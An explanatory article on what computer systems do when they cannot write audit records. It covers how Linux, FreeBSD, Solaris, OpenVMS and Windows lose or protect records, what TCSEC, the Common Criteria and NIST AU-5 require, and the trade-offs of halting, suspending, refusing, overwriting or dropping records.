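# When the audit trail cannot be written: halting, refusing actions or losing records

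## How audit records are made and how they get lost

An audit trail is a stored sequence of records showing who did what on a computer system, and when. Operating systems, most databases and many server programs keep one, and investigators use it after a break-in or a leak. According to *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), which the US government's National Computer Security Center wrote for manufacturers and system owners, a typical record gives the date and time, the user, the type of event, whether it succeeded, and the name of the file or other object concerned. The guide also describes the trail as a way to expose and deter misuse and to help measure the damage when an attack succeeds. If recording fails, the system must either stop some or all of its work or continue without a record.

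Suppose a company's file server records every opening of a payroll file, and an administrator adds a rule that also records every file the backup program reads. The log disk normally has room for several weeks of records, but the backup starts at midnight and the disk is full by ten past three. Nobody is on duty. Staff in another time zone are still opening payroll files, and the server can no longer record who they are. It can stop serving files, in which case those staff lose a night's work, or keep serving them, in which case anyone with access can copy the payroll until morning without being recorded. Brown (1987), in *Guidelines for Audit Log Mechanisms in Secure Computer Systems*, considered what should happen on small machines without a full-time operator when the person responsible for changing the log tape or disk does not act in time.

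An auditable action is one that the system's current settings require it to record. (The 1987 guide's "auditable event" is broader, covering anything an administrator could choose to record.) When recording fails, a system *fails closed* if it stops the actions it should have recorded and *fails open* if it lets them continue unrecorded. The recording software is part of the trusted computing base (the hardware and software that enforce a system's security policy) so that ordinary users cannot alter or bypass it.

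*Influence of Logging Frameworks on Bind9* (2026), a study of logging in a name server, describes a memory buffer that can return an error to the server when it has no room for another log message. The server then most likely drops the message and answers the client anyway, which is called failing open. If the operator needs a record of every request, the server can drop the request instead.

### From the system call to the disk

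When a payroll clerk opens a file on a Linux server, the clerk's program cannot access the disk directly, so it makes a system call, a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system). *Ellipsis* (Bansal, Kandikuppa and colleagues, 2022) describes what happens next. While handling the call, the kernel compares it with the audit rules that the administrator has loaded. If a rule matches, the kernel creates a record and places it in the kernel queue, which holds audit records in memory until a program writes them to disk. The kernel then returns control to the clerk's program, and the file is open.

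At first, the record exists only in memory. A kernel thread called kauditd takes it from the queue and passes it to the audit daemon, auditd, a background program that writes records to a log file. The record becomes durable, able to survive a crash or power loss, only when it reaches the disk. Many sites also send a copy to a remote collector, a separate machine that an intruder on the server cannot easily reach. Solaris has a similar arrangement. Oracle's *How Does Auditing Work?* (2020) describes records going into a queue and then to plugins for storage.

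Records can go missing at every step of this process. If no audit rule matches an event, the kernel makes no record of it. This is a gap in the settings, not a failure of recording, but it can be large. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) compared seven sets of audit rules with 164 published attacks on operating-system kernels. Five of the sets would each have recorded nothing from more than 40 percent of the attacks.

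If a rule does match, the kernel may lack the memory to build the record. A comment in an older version of the Linux kernel source lists this cause of loss along with a full queue and a deliberate limit on records per second. The limit protects the machine from a flood of records but discards any that exceed it. The kernel can also fail to pass the record to the daemon. Users of *go-audit*, an alternative to auditd, see the error "no buffer space available" when the program reads records more slowly than the system produces them.

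Further along, the disk may be full or broken, or the power may fail before a record reaches it. The network between the server and the collector may also go down. Slack's *syscall auditing at scale* describes sending records off the machine immediately and saving them to the local disk when the collector is unreachable, so a long network fault can eventually fill the disk.

On Linux, the kernel and the audit daemon handle different faults. Grubb (2013), in *What constitutes -f failure?*, explained that the kernel's failure setting covers only the kernel's own problems, such as a full queue or a broken link to the daemon. The daemon has separate settings for its own errors. If an administrator configures only one of the two, the server may therefore halt when the queue overflows but keep running without records when the disk fills.

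### Slow failures, fast failures and dead daemons

Brown treated the log medium's capacity and its write speed as separate design problems, and they still fail in different ways. A disk usually fills over hours or days. The system can measure the remaining space and warn somebody, who can delete old files or add storage. Some systems also allow for records still waiting in memory. FreeBSD's *audit worker* source code compares the free space with the estimated size of these records and goes into a fail-stop state when they would use it up.

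Heavy auditing can shorten those hours to minutes. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich simulated a mail server for three minutes while auditd recorded all the system calls relevant to tracing an attack, which produced 26 gigabytes of log. At that rate, 100 gigabytes of free space would last less than twelve minutes.

A burst of activity can overflow the kernel queue far sooner, even when the disk is almost empty. Gandhi and colleagues measured memcached, a common caching program, making more than 66,000 system calls per second on each processor core of their test machine. They estimated that the link from kernel to daemon could carry about 32,000 small packets per second. If every call left one record, the queue would grow by about 34,000 records per second. A queue of 8,192 records, the Linux default according to Bansal and colleagues, would fill in about a quarter of a second. No operator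 can respond to a warning in that time, so what happens depends on settings made beforehand.

A larger queue helps with a short burst of records but does little against a sustained load. Bansal and colleagues audited the autopilot software of a small drone on a Raspberry Pi computer, using a queue that could hold 50,000 records, the largest the machine could run without crashing or hanging. Linux still lost records whenever the autopilot's main loop ran faster than 100 times a second, and the queue stayed close to full for most of the run, partly because records piled up while kauditd waited for its turn on the processor.

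When records keep arriving faster than the daemon can store them, the system has to slow the work down or lose records. Sekar and colleagues saw both on the mail-server test. Two research collectors, CamFlow and ProvBPF, lost about 66 and 98 percent of the events the researchers counted. Auditd lost none, but it made the test run about eight times slower.

That result does not make auditd safe from loss. The tests used a single thread, and the drone experiment shows that auditd can lose records under other conditions. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) ran 16 threads at once and found that QuickLog2, a logger built on auditd, lost more than 90 percent of its records in six of seven stress tests. They attributed the losses to auditd discarding records under load. But QuickLog2 adds a cryptographic step that can also hold up records in the kernel, so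 the figure overstates what an unmodified auditd would lose.

The audit daemon can also crash, stop or become disconnected, even when the disk has plenty of space and the workload is light. If the daemon hangs and nothing else empties the queue, even ten records a second will fill 8,192 places in under fourteen minutes. The symptoms then resemble those of a burst, but a bigger queue only delays them, and the daemon must be running again to fix the problem. An intruder with administrator rights can also stop the daemon on purpose.

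### Why systems queue records

Making every auditable action wait until its record is on the disk would be too slow for a busy server, though it might be tolerable for the payroll files alone. Each separate write to a disk or a network has a fixed overhead, however small the record. Even at a tenth of a millisecond per write, the 66,000 records from one second of memcached's work would take 6.6 seconds to write one after another. With a queue, the daemon can write many records at once while the programs keep running.

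Queued auditing already slows a system considerably. Gandhi and colleagues measured an overhead of up to 261 percent when auditd recorded every system call. When they discarded each record as soon as the kernel had created it, memcached's throughput was still a third below normal, which means much of the slowdown occurs before anything is written to disk. The Linux audit system was not meant for such volumes. In a 2015 mailing-list discussion, *Linux audit performance impact*, one participant wrote that events should be rare and that hundreds per second mean something is seriously wrong with the rules.

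Queueing leaves records waiting where a crash or an intruder can destroy them. To measure how many are at risk, Sekar and colleagues killed a test program at a random moment and counted the records that still arrived in the log file afterwards. For auditd the average was about 79,000 records in the mail-server test and 88,000 in a test that repeatedly launched small programs. A power cut at that moment would have erased them all. An attacker who had just gained control of the machine could also have erased them, and the lost records would be the ones describing the break-in.

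An attacker may have time to tamper with a record before the system protects it. Gandhi and colleagues loaded a hostile kernel module that overwrote a chosen memory address in about 5 milliseconds, while the best earlier system they examined could take 15 milliseconds to put a record out of an attacker's reach. Cryptographic tags of the kind Zhao and colleagues use let an auditor detect that someone has altered or removed records, but they do not restore them.

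Some systems delay only certain events until their records are safe. *HardLog*, the best earlier system, stores records on a dedicated audit device. It holds back infrequent, security-critical events until their records are safe there, and sends the records of frequent, less critical events a little later. OmniLog, built by Gandhi and colleagues, makes every system call wait, but only until its record is in a region of memory that the operating system cannot touch. Its average slowdown was under 4 percent. Because memory loses its contents without power, OmniLog also has to catch a shutdown or reset and save the remaining records first. A system can protect records from an intruder without making them durable, or the reverse.

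### Actions that can wait and events that cannot

The kernel can make an action wait only if there is a process to suspend. When the clerk's program asks to open a file, the kernel can put the program to sleep and wake it when the queue has room. Oracle's *Audit Service Glossary* (2020) calls such events synchronous and says they are the majority. Asynchronous events belong to no process. The glossary gives the initial boot of the system as an example, and an interrupt, a signal by which hardware breaks into whatever the processor is doing, presents the same problem. With no process to suspend, Solaris must either count the lost record and continue or bring down the whole machine, according to Oracle's *Audit Policies for Asynchronous and Synchronous Events* (2014).

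An audited event with no known user can still have a process. The system may be unable to identify who attempted a failed login, but a process is handling the attempt, and the kernel can make that process wait.

Even an ordinary process can wait only at certain points. While running in the kernel, it may hold locks, which keep other programs away from shared data. If it sleeps while holding one, every program that needs that lock stops too. *Wait for backlog to clear when generating messages* (Woodhouse, 2005) changed Linux so that callers able to sleep waited up to 60 seconds for room in the queue. Previously, the kernel had dropped the record at once when the queue was full, and it still did not wait for callers that could not sleep.

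FreeBSD ran into the same restriction much later. Its kernel used to wait for room in the queue when it added the finished record at the end of the system call, when the calling thread might still hold locks. Belousov (2025), in *move the wait from the queue length from the commit to alloc*, moved the wait to the point where the kernel first sets up the record. A useful side effect is that the kernel now waits before it opens a file rather than after. The check does not reserve a place in the queue, so several threads can pass it together and push the queue over its limit, by at most the number of system calls in progress.

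### What a gap in the trail means

Suppose the payroll file appears on a public website a week after the night the disk filled. The audit trail is intact until 3:10 a.m. and again from the morning, when somebody freed space. Investigators cannot use it to tell whether anyone opened the file between those times, or who. A clerk who was logged in at 4 a.m. cannot use it to clear their name. Investigators may find other evidence, such as network logs.

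The person under investigation may also have caused the gap. The National Computer Security Center advised that a long absence of data could indicate a compromise, because an intruder might have altered the audit software to stop it writing. Sekar and colleagues point out a less noticeable method, in which an attacker waits for a busy period, or creates one with traffic that looks harmless, so that the overload causes the evidence to be lost.

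Investigators are worse off when they do not know that records are missing. *WOOTdroid* (2026), a study of tracing on Android phones, describes a widely used kernel tracing facility that silently overwrites its oldest entries when the program reading them falls behind. The surviving entries then look like a complete history. If a system counts the entries it loses, investigators can at least see that there is a gap, but the count does not show which actions are missing.

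## What security standards require when recording fails

The US Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1985, the international Common Criteria and the US government's control catalog, NIST SP 800-53, all contain requirements for audit trails, but none requires every system to shut down completely when recording fails. The audit clause of the 1985 Criteria does not cover such failures. A profile written under the Common Criteria in 1999 required products to be able to stop auditable actions, but let administrators choose another response. NIST leaves the choice of response to each organization. Microsoft nevertheless describes a Windows shutdown setting as a requirement for certification under both the 1985 Criteria and the Common Criteria.

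### The 1985 Criteria

The US Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria in 1983 and adopted a slightly revised version as a standard in December 1985. Evaluators used the Criteria to place products in one of seven classes, from D (minimal protection) up to A1. Brown explains that auditing starts at class C2 because it is the lowest class in which a system identifies each user individually.

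The C2 audit clause in the Department of Defense's *Requirement Directory*, an appendix that arranges the Criteria by subject, requires the trusted computing base to be able to create and maintain an audit trail, protect it from tampering and destruction, and restrict who can read it. The trusted computing base must also be able to record logins, the opening and deletion of files and other objects, the actions of operators and administrators, and other security-relevant events. The clause specifies what each record must contain and requires that an administrator be able to audit chosen users. It does not mention a full disk, a lost record or halting. Classes B1 and B2 add more events and details to record, B3 adds a mechanism that watches for signs of an imminent violation, and A1 adds no audit requirements.

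C2 probably does not require a machine to halt when its audit log fills, since an owner may switch off recording entirely. An evaluator could argue that C2 implies a duty to stop unrecorded actions, because its identification clause requires the system to be able to link a user's identity to "all auditable actions taken by that individual". A server that keeps opening payroll files after its log has filled cannot do that. But the clause requires only a capability, and the National Computer Security Center did not expect every owner to use it. In its audit guide, the Center accepted that an administrator might choose to record no events at all, though it did not recommend this. It explained that the purpose was to give owners the means of meeting the Criteria, not to impose the Criteria on people who did not want them.

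Halting also fits badly with the testing requirement for class B1. Testers must make sure that no unauthorized user or program can leave the system unable to respond to other users. If a machine halts when its log is full, an ordinary user could cause this by opening audited files until the disk is full. At B3, the system must act on its own when suspicious events accumulate, taking the least disruptive action that ends them. The Center commented that halting should be the last resort. The B3 rule covers suspected attacks, not recording failures, so it does not specify what to do about a full disk.

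### The official advice of 1987

The Center's audit guide does deal with a full disk. If the storage medium fills before anybody replaces it, the operating system "shall detect this" and take an appropriate action. The guide gives five examples:

1. Tell the operator that the medium is full, then stop and require a restart.
2. Store new records on a temporary medium, with the same protection as the usual one, and move them later.
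3. Delay new actions or slow down current ones, to prevent any action that needs the audit mechanism.
4. Stop until staff make more space.
5. Stop auditing entirely, if the security administrator has decided on this.

The Center called stopping and restarting a valid option, but warned that it creates "a severe threat of denial-of-service attacks". Anyone able to generate enough audit records could stop the machine and make it unavailable to its users.

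It is unclear how binding this passage was. It uses "shall", which the preface reserves for requirements of the Criteria, while "should" marks the Center's own recommendations. Yet the C2 audit clause does not require a system to detect a full medium, and the guide states that its recommendations add nothing to the Criteria, the only measure for evaluating a system. Even if an evaluator treated the "shall" as binding, they could not have insisted on a halt, because the examples include continuing with no auditing.

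The guide also requires the system to audit whatever it does in response to the overflow. A full disk has no room for another record, so a designer has to reserve space in advance or write the record somewhere else. The Center allowed one exception. A response may start automatically without leaving a record if the administrator's decision is already built into the system's logic. That would cover the unattended payroll server, where any response must follow from earlier settings. Investigators would then have to work out from those settings what the server did.

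Brown's guidelines, written at the Aerospace Corporation under contract to the Center, treat a burst of records more leniently than a full disk. They list four possible responses when records arrive faster than the system can store them: delaying all other processes, reporting the loss on a separate device such as a printing console, shutting down, or writing a message in the log that records have been lost. Brown suggested the log message, provided such losses were about as rare as serious flaws in the storage medium. The drone autopilot that Bansal and colleagues audited did not meet that condition, so a log message would not have been enough by Brown's standard.

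Brown wrote that the system must warn the responsible person before the disk fills and, once it is full, "lock all further auditable accesses" until somebody replaces it. Under this rule, nobody could open a payroll file on the payroll server after 3:10 a.m. The backup would stop too, but staff could still use files that the server does not audit.

Brown then allowed exceptions if nobody acts in time. The machine could stop and wait, store records temporarily in a protected file on the main disk, or notify everyone online and continue without auditing. Administrators should have at least two of these options to choose from. Brown considered continuing without auditing "particularly dangerous", since any intruder would also learn from the announcement that the system is no longer recording them. He still accepted it as valid, because an administrator might know that no sensitive files were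 available at the time.

### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), which later replaced the 1985 Criteria, contain a catalog of security requirements. A government agency or industry group can select requirements from the catalog to write a protection profile, which describes what a type of product must do. A manufacturer writes a security target for its own product, and evaluators test the product against that target. A requirement in the catalog applies to a product only if its protection profile or security target includes it.

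The Information Systems Security Organization's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) carried the C2 requirements over into the Common Criteria. Unlike the C2 clause, it explicitly covers what happens when the audit trail is full. The system must raise an alarm when the trail passes a set limit, for example 75 percent of its capacity. Once the trail is full, the system must "be able to prevent auditable events", except those of an authorized administrator. According to a note, this is the minimum, and a product may also offer other choices, such as ignoring auditable actions or switching to a degraded mode. The system's owner therefore does not have to use the prevention option.

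Preventing auditable events is narrower than halting. A system can satisfy the profile by refusing actions that need a record, such as opening the payroll file, while everything else keeps running. A halt also prevents auditable events, but it stops all other work too.

Administrators are exempt so that they can log in and free some space. The profile's rationale is that the trail will be complete for everyone else. However, an administrator's own actions may go unrecorded while the disk is full, so a dishonest administrator has a reason to fill it. The profile also accepts that a power or hardware failure will probably destroy some of the records still in memory. The developer must document the likely loss and show that it is as small as possible.

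The current catalog, the Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022), covers the storage of audit data in five components. Their numbers have changed since the 1999 profile:

| Component in CC:2022 | Earlier number | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| FAU_STG.1 | none | Where the system stores audit data |
| FAU_STG.2 | FAU_STG.1 | Protecting stored records from deletion and alteration |
| FAU_STG.3 | FAU_STG.2 | How much stored data must survive a full disk, a failure or an attack |
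| FAU_STG.4 | FAU_STG.3 | What the system does when stored data passes a set limit |
| FAU_STG.5 | FAU_STG.4 | What the system does when storage is full |

The renumbering can mislead anyone who compares products evaluated at different times. In an older security target, FAU_STG.4 covers what happens when the disk is full, but in a new one it may mean only that the system sends a warning when the disk is 75 percent full.

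FAU_STG.5 offers three responses when audit storage is full. The system can ignore the events it should have audited, prevent them unless an authorized user with special rights causes them, or overwrite the oldest records. The profile or security target specifies one of these and can add other actions, with conditions for each. The evaluator then checks that the product behaves as the document describes.

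Two of the three responses in the component "Prevention of audit data loss" still lose data. If the system ignores events, the payroll trail has a gap after 3:10 a.m. If it overwrites old records, the trail after 3:10 a.m. is complete, but the backup's records gradually replace those from earlier weeks. An attacker could then erase evidence by generating a flood of harmless events.

FAU_STG.5 applies only when storage is full. It does not cover a server whose kernel queue overflows while its disk is nearly empty, or one whose audit daemon has crashed. A buyer who wants a guarantee for those cases has to look for it elsewhere in the security target.

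CC:2022 includes a milder form of the Center's rule that a system should audit its own response. Where a product's requirements include generating audit records, it recommends that the actions taken because of a storage failure be auditable. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) collects corrections to this edition. Some are mandatory, so anyone writing a new security target needs to check it as well.

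### NIST control AU-5

SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is meant for federal agencies and others that adopt it. It applies to the organization that runs a system, not the company that makes the product. Control AU-5, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, covers failures of audit logging. The organization must alert people it has named, within a period it has set, and take any additional actions it has chosen. NIST's examples are overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system and ceasing to generate records. NIST also allows an organization to do nothing beyond sending the alert.

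The payroll company could therefore comply by having the server alert the duty administrator within an hour and keep running. AU-5 does cover more kinds of failure than FAU_STG.5. It includes software and hardware errors and failures in capturing records, as well as full storage. An organization can choose different actions according to the failure's type, place and severity. For example, it might refuse access to payroll files when the disk is full but only send an alert when the connection to the remote collector fails.

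The alert is more useful the sooner it arrives. CIP's *CR2.10 Response to audit process failure*, guidance on a similar requirement for an industrial Linux platform, suggests a script that checks disk space every hour and sends an email when space is low. On a server as busy as the one Sekar and colleagues simulated, the disk could fill soon after one check, and the email could arrive most of an hour after the server began losing records.

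NIST groups its controls into baselines, the minimum sets for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. AU-5 itself is in all three. For high-impact systems, the baseline adds two enhancements, which are optional extensions of a control:

- AU-5(1) requires a warning when log storage reaches a chosen percentage of its capacity.
- AU-5(2) requires a real-time alert for failures that the organization has selected.

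AU-5(4) covers shutdown. It is in none of the baselines, including the one for high-impact systems and the separate ones for operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. An organization that adopts AU-5(4) decides which failures trigger a response and chooses one or more of three responses: a full shutdown, a partial shutdown, and a degraded mode in which only limited functions remain available. On the payroll server, a partial shutdown could mean closing the payroll folder and leaving the rest of the server running.

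AU-5(4) does not apply if "an alternate audit logging capability exists". AU-5(5) provides for such a capability, and the organization defines what it must do. A second log on another machine could let the payroll server keep working without a gap in its records. Read literally, the exception applies if the alternative exists, even if it is not working at the time. An organization that relies on the exception should check that the backup log does not share a disk, a network link or an audit daemon with the main one, because if a shared daemon crashes, neither log will receive records. AU-5(5) is not in any baseline either, nor is AU-5(3), which rejects or delays network traffic above set limits to stay within log storage capacity.

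Other governments use the control as well. The Gouvernement du Québec's *Intervention en cas d'échec du processus de journalisation des données de vérification* (2026) has the same first step, which is to alert chosen staff within a period the organization sets.

Hardening guides, which turn general controls into specific settings, can be stricter. ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur* lists a rule that a database must shut down by default when auditing fails, or at least be configurable to do so. STIG Viewer's *TOSS must take appropriate action when an audit processing failure occurs* (2026), which covers a version of Linux built for US national laboratories, permits other approved actions when "availability is an overriding concern".

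### Microsoft's account of the requirement

Windows has a policy setting that shuts the computer down when it cannot write an event to the security log. According to Microsoft's *Audit*, the reference page for this setting, C2 and Common Criteria certification require a system to prevent auditable events when it cannot log them, and Microsoft "has chosen to meet this requirement by halting the system".

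The 1999 Common Criteria profile required a product to have a way of preventing auditable events when the audit trail was full. Microsoft's *Appendix B*, which matches Windows audit events to Common Criteria components, cites that profile's section numbers. The Windows option to halt the system provides one way to meet the requirement, but the profile did not require a halt or require owners to turn the option on. The wider Common Criteria require neither, since an author may choose to have the product ignore auditable events or overwrite records instead. Microsoft leaves the option disabled by default on servers, domain controllers and client computers.

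The same appendix lists an event that Windows writes when it has lost some audit messages because it ran out of resources to queue them. Windows has to be running to write that event, so Microsoft's evaluation material allowed for some losses without a halt.

The claim about C2 is harder to support. The audit clause contains no such requirement, and the Center's guide permitted a system to stop auditing and keep running. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* summarizes the auditing requirement as the ability to "thoroughly audit user and system actions" and does not mention failure. Evaluators may still have applied a stricter rule. The Center issued formal interpretations of the Criteria, and Brown's reference list includes two, from 1984 and 1985. An interpretation on full audit logs could have required systems to be able to prevent unrecorded actions, as the 1999 profile later did, which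 would explain Microsoft's wording.

It is also inaccurate to call Windows "certified", because evaluators rate a product, while certification applies to one installation, including its hardware, software and surroundings. According to Microsoft's *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT*, "no operating system is ever C2 certified". Brown noted that the designated approving authority, the official responsible for accepting a Defense Department system's risks, made the final decision on that system. That official could require a particular machine to halt even though the Criteria did not.

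A site could also adopt the halt by copying an evaluated configuration, the exact settings under which a product passed its evaluation. Microsoft's *Deploying Windows NT 4.0 in a C2 Evaluated Configuration* describes six of these for different server and workstation roles, and refers administrators to a separate security guide for the authoritative settings. If such a guide includes the shutdown setting, a site that wants to match the evaluated system has to turn it on, whether or not the Criteria required it. An administrator told that the setting is compulsory should ask which configuration, protection profile or approving official requires it.

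## The possible responses and what each one guarantees

When the payroll server can no longer record who opens a file, it can respond in seven ways. From most to least disruptive, it can halt the machine, suspend the process, refuse the single action, switch to a second store, overwrite the oldest records, drop new records and count them, or drop them silently. The five responses the National Computer Security Center suggests all fit on this list. Many products combine several, for example by suspending processes first and halting if that fails.

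### Stopping work

A halt stops every process, so nobody can do anything further on the machine, recorded or not. This affects everyone who uses it, including staff who never open a payroll file. Restarting may not help, because the disk is still full. Red Hat's *Why the system shutdowns abruptly with security audit error?* describes Linux servers that shut down when audit disk space ran low and then shut down again while booting.

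When a system halts, its audit trail stops and then resumes at the next startup. A power cut leaves the same pattern, and an intruder can imitate it. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) describes attackers who alter a log and then crash the machine so that the damage looks accidental.

Suspension affects only processes that attempt something auditable. If they can wait indefinitely, the system loses no records while they wait, and the clerk's program continues normally once there is room. Until then, the clerk's window is frozen, with no explanation. HP's security guide for OpenVMS, an operating system for business servers, tells administrators that if many processes are suspended for no apparent reason, the audit disk is probably full.

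When audit messages build up in memory, OpenVMS first suspends the processes with the most messages waiting. By default, once 100 messages are waiting, it suspends any process that has five or more of them. At 200 it suspends any process with two or more, and at 300 any process with a message waiting. On the payroll server, OpenVMS would suspend the backup early, while a clerk who had opened one file could keep working until 300 messages were waiting.

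Suspension can affect more sessions than the operator intended. Simon Brown (2005), an OpenVMS operator, wrote a program that received audit messages as the system produced them. When the program got stuck during a test that generated thousands of messages, every terminal session on the machine froze. Brown had set OpenVMS to discard old messages as a last resort, but that setting applies only when the audit server runs out of memory, and the system had probably suspended the sessions well before then.

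Afterwards, the trail shows a lull but no missing actions. Some systems keep more evidence. For example, *Managing Auditing in Oracle Solaris 11.4* (Oracle, 2020) describes a counter of how many times Solaris has made a thread wait for room in the audit queue.

If the server refuses the action instead, the clerk gets an error message at once and can do something else. When the audit trail for a disk volume was full, Novell's NetWare, a network file server, refused any service that might need auditing, even if the particular request would have left no record. When the trail for a container, a branch of the network's directory, was full, NetWare refused only events that would have produced a record.

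Refusing only the actions that need a record inconveniences fewer people, but the system has to know in advance which actions those are. That can depend on the outcome, since an administrator may want to record only failed attempts. FreeBSD's kernel therefore prepares a record if either success or failure would require one, then discards it at the end of the system call if it isn't needed.

When the audit trail is full, a refused attempt usually leaves no record in it. If someone tried to open the payroll file forty times during that period, investigators would have to learn of it from error messages kept elsewhere. NetWare also sent a warning to the server console and to any auditor who was logged in, which at least showed when the trail filled.

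### Keeping work going

A second store lets both the work and the recording continue until that store fails too. The owner pays for the extra storage, and an investigator has to combine the two sets of records. On Vault, a server that keeps passwords and other secrets, investigators have to combine records even when nothing has gone wrong. Vault accepts a request if it can log it to at least one of its audit devices (the places it sends records), so HashiCorp's *Audit devices* advises readers to combine the logs from all of them for a complete record.

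The audit daemon on IRIX, Silicon Graphics' version of Unix, combined a second store with a halt. According to the *nix Documentation Project's *satd*, the administrator could list several places for the trail, and the daemon moved to another when one filled up. When all were full, it switched the system to single-user mode, in which only an administrator can work. During a short grace period, it wrote the remaining records to an emergency file in space it had reserved earlier.

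Casey Schaufler posted the daemon's source code to a Linux audit mailing list. The grace period was ten seconds and the reserve was 250,000 bytes, enough for 25,000 bytes of records a second over that period. The mail server that Sekar and colleagues simulated would have used up the reserve in less than two milliseconds. If writing to the emergency file failed, the daemon logged a warning that the system would "probably hang soon" and exited.

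The code also shows how using a second store can lead to overwriting. If the administrator listed ordinary files instead of directories, the daemon emptied each file when opening it, so returning to an earlier file erased the records there.

Overwriting the oldest records never interrupts anyone's work, but investigators may need those records months later. NetWare could be set to keep up to 15 old audit files and delete the oldest to make room for another, though Novell advised against this because the trail would then begin later than it should. When its audit server runs out of room, OpenVMS by default discards the oldest messages still in memory, which leaves a gap in the middle of the trail.

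When a system drops records and counts them, work continues and investigators can learn how many records were lost, but not which actions those records described. Solaris counts dropped records for each zone, a separate environment within one machine. In Faith's *audit.c*, the main source file for Linux auditing, the count is held in the kernel's memory, so it returns to zero when the machine restarts. A monitoring program should copy the count elsewhere at regular intervals, which also narrows down when the losses occurred.

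Silent dropping guarantees only that work continues. It can happen even on a system that normally counts its losses. In the version of Linux that includes Faith's file, if the audit daemon has gone away and the administrator did not enable auditing at startup, the kernel tries to copy the waiting record to its general message log, then discards it without raising the count of lost records.

| Response | What it guarantees | Who bears the cost | What a later reader can see |
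|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the machine | No further actions of any kind | Everyone who uses the machine | Records stop, then resume at startup, as after any crash |
| Suspend the process | No losses while the wait lasts | Users of audited programs and anyone who depends on them | A lull, and on some systems a count of waits |
| Refuse the action | No further actions of the refused kind | Users who need that action | Errors or warnings outside the trail |
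| Switch to a second store | Recording continues until the second store fails | The owner, and investigators who must combine the records | Records in two places |
| Overwrite the oldest records | The newest records survive and work continues | Investigators who need the older ones | A late start, or a hole if the system discards records from memory |
| Drop and count | Work continues and the number of lost records is known | Investigators and people under suspicion | A number, if someone saved it |
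| Drop silently | Work continues | Investigators and people under suspicion | Nothing |

### Recording before or after the action

Refusing or suspending an action prevents unrecorded actions only if the system checks for a recording failure before it acts and the record then survives. Suppose a payroll clerk changes the bank account that receives a colleague's salary, and the power fails during the operation. The server could make the record durable before changing the account number, change the number before writing the record, or place the record in a memory queue and change the number while the audit daemon writes the record to disk.

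The table assumes that a finished change is safely on the disk. An interruption partway through a step counts as not finishing it.

| When the power fails | Durable record, then action | Action, then durable record | Record queued while the action proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either step finishes | No change, no record | No change, no record | No change, no record |
| After one step finishes | Record of a change that never happened | Change without a record | Either of these, depending on which step finished first |
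| After both steps finish | Change and record | Change and record | Change and record |

Only writing the record durably before making the change rules out an unrecorded change. The trail may then contain changes that never happened. An investigator who took such a record at face value could accuse a clerk of redirecting a salary when the account number never changed.

Operating systems generally do not work this way. Brown suggested in 1987 that systems should call the audit routine immediately after each auditable event. FreeBSD adds the finished record to its queue only when the system call ends, and Linux lets the program continue while the record is still in memory.

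A record written before an event cannot be complete, because the C2 audit clause requires each record to state whether the event succeeded or failed, which is not determined until the system attempts it.

When an action only reads data, the harm comes when the data leaves the server, so the server can read a file, make the record durable and only then send the contents to whoever requested it. HashiCorp's *Audit Devices* describes a similar rule, which requires at least one device to store the log entry before Vault completes a request. Holding back the reply can't prevent a change to data, because the server has already made the change by then.

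### Intent records and outcome records

A system can get the benefits of recording both before and after an action by writing two records. It writes an intent record when it is about to try the action and an outcome record of what happened afterwards. Both need the same identifier so that a reader can match them. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, supports this by giving each request a unique audit ID and labelling each record with the stage the request had reached, as described in *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*.

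If the intent record is always durable before the action starts, a reader can draw a conclusion from each combination:

- With no intent record, the action never started.
- With both records, the reader knows the result.
- With only an intent record, the case is uncertain. The system may have stopped before the action, partway through it or after it, or it may have lost the outcome record.

A crash can still leave it unclear whether an action took place, but an investigator can use the intent and outcome records to find which actions need checking. If the clerk's change has only an intent record, the investigator can look at the account number to see whether it changed. The server could make the same check after a restart and write a late outcome record. Neither could determine whether someone had read a file.

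Only the intent record has to be durable before the action. The outcome record can go through the ordinary queue, although a crash will then leave more actions whose outcome is uncertain. Because a durable write for every action would slow a busy server too much, a site might use intent records for payroll changes and leave routine file access to the queue.

The system should also reserve space for the outcome record before it starts an action, or it may finish the action and be unable to record the result. Debian's *audit.go*, part of the Kubernetes source code, defines a strict setting under which a request fails if the server cannot log it on arrival. The setting does not cover the record written after the change. Kubernetes's sample audit policy omits the record made on arrival, so a site that copied the policy and turned on the strict setting would have no intent records, and the setting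 would probably have nothing to check.

If the account numbers and the audit trail are in the same database, the server can avoid the uncertainty by saving the change and its record in a single transaction, so that after a crash either both are saved or neither is. Cancelling the transaction also removes the record of the attempt, so a site that tracks failed attempts still needs to record them separately.

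That solution does not work for outside systems. Suppose the payroll server writes an intent record, instructs a bank to pay salaries and loses power before it receives an answer. Its disk does not show whether the bank paid. If the server writes the outcome record before sending the instruction, it records a payment that may never happen. If it waits for the bank's confirmation, there is a period when the bank has paid but the server's disk does not show it. Any order of steps leaves a period when the two records can disagree, because two separate machines cannot update their records in one indivisible step.

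Even without a crash, the server may have no record of whether the bank carried out an instruction, because the network can lose the bank's reply. The server can put a unique number on each instruction and ask about it later, but this works only if the bank records the numbers and answers. Until the bank answers, the accurate entry in the trail is "unknown". AI agents face the same problem when their tools send email or place orders.

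### Why a halt leaves gaps

Halting the machine still leaves the trail incomplete, because records in memory are lost when it stops. On a server as busy as the one Sekar and colleagues simulated, the loss could be tens of thousands of records. OpenVMS usually transfers records from memory to disk every five minutes, so a crash could erase up to five minutes of records. Administrators can shorten the interval, but this slows the system somewhat.

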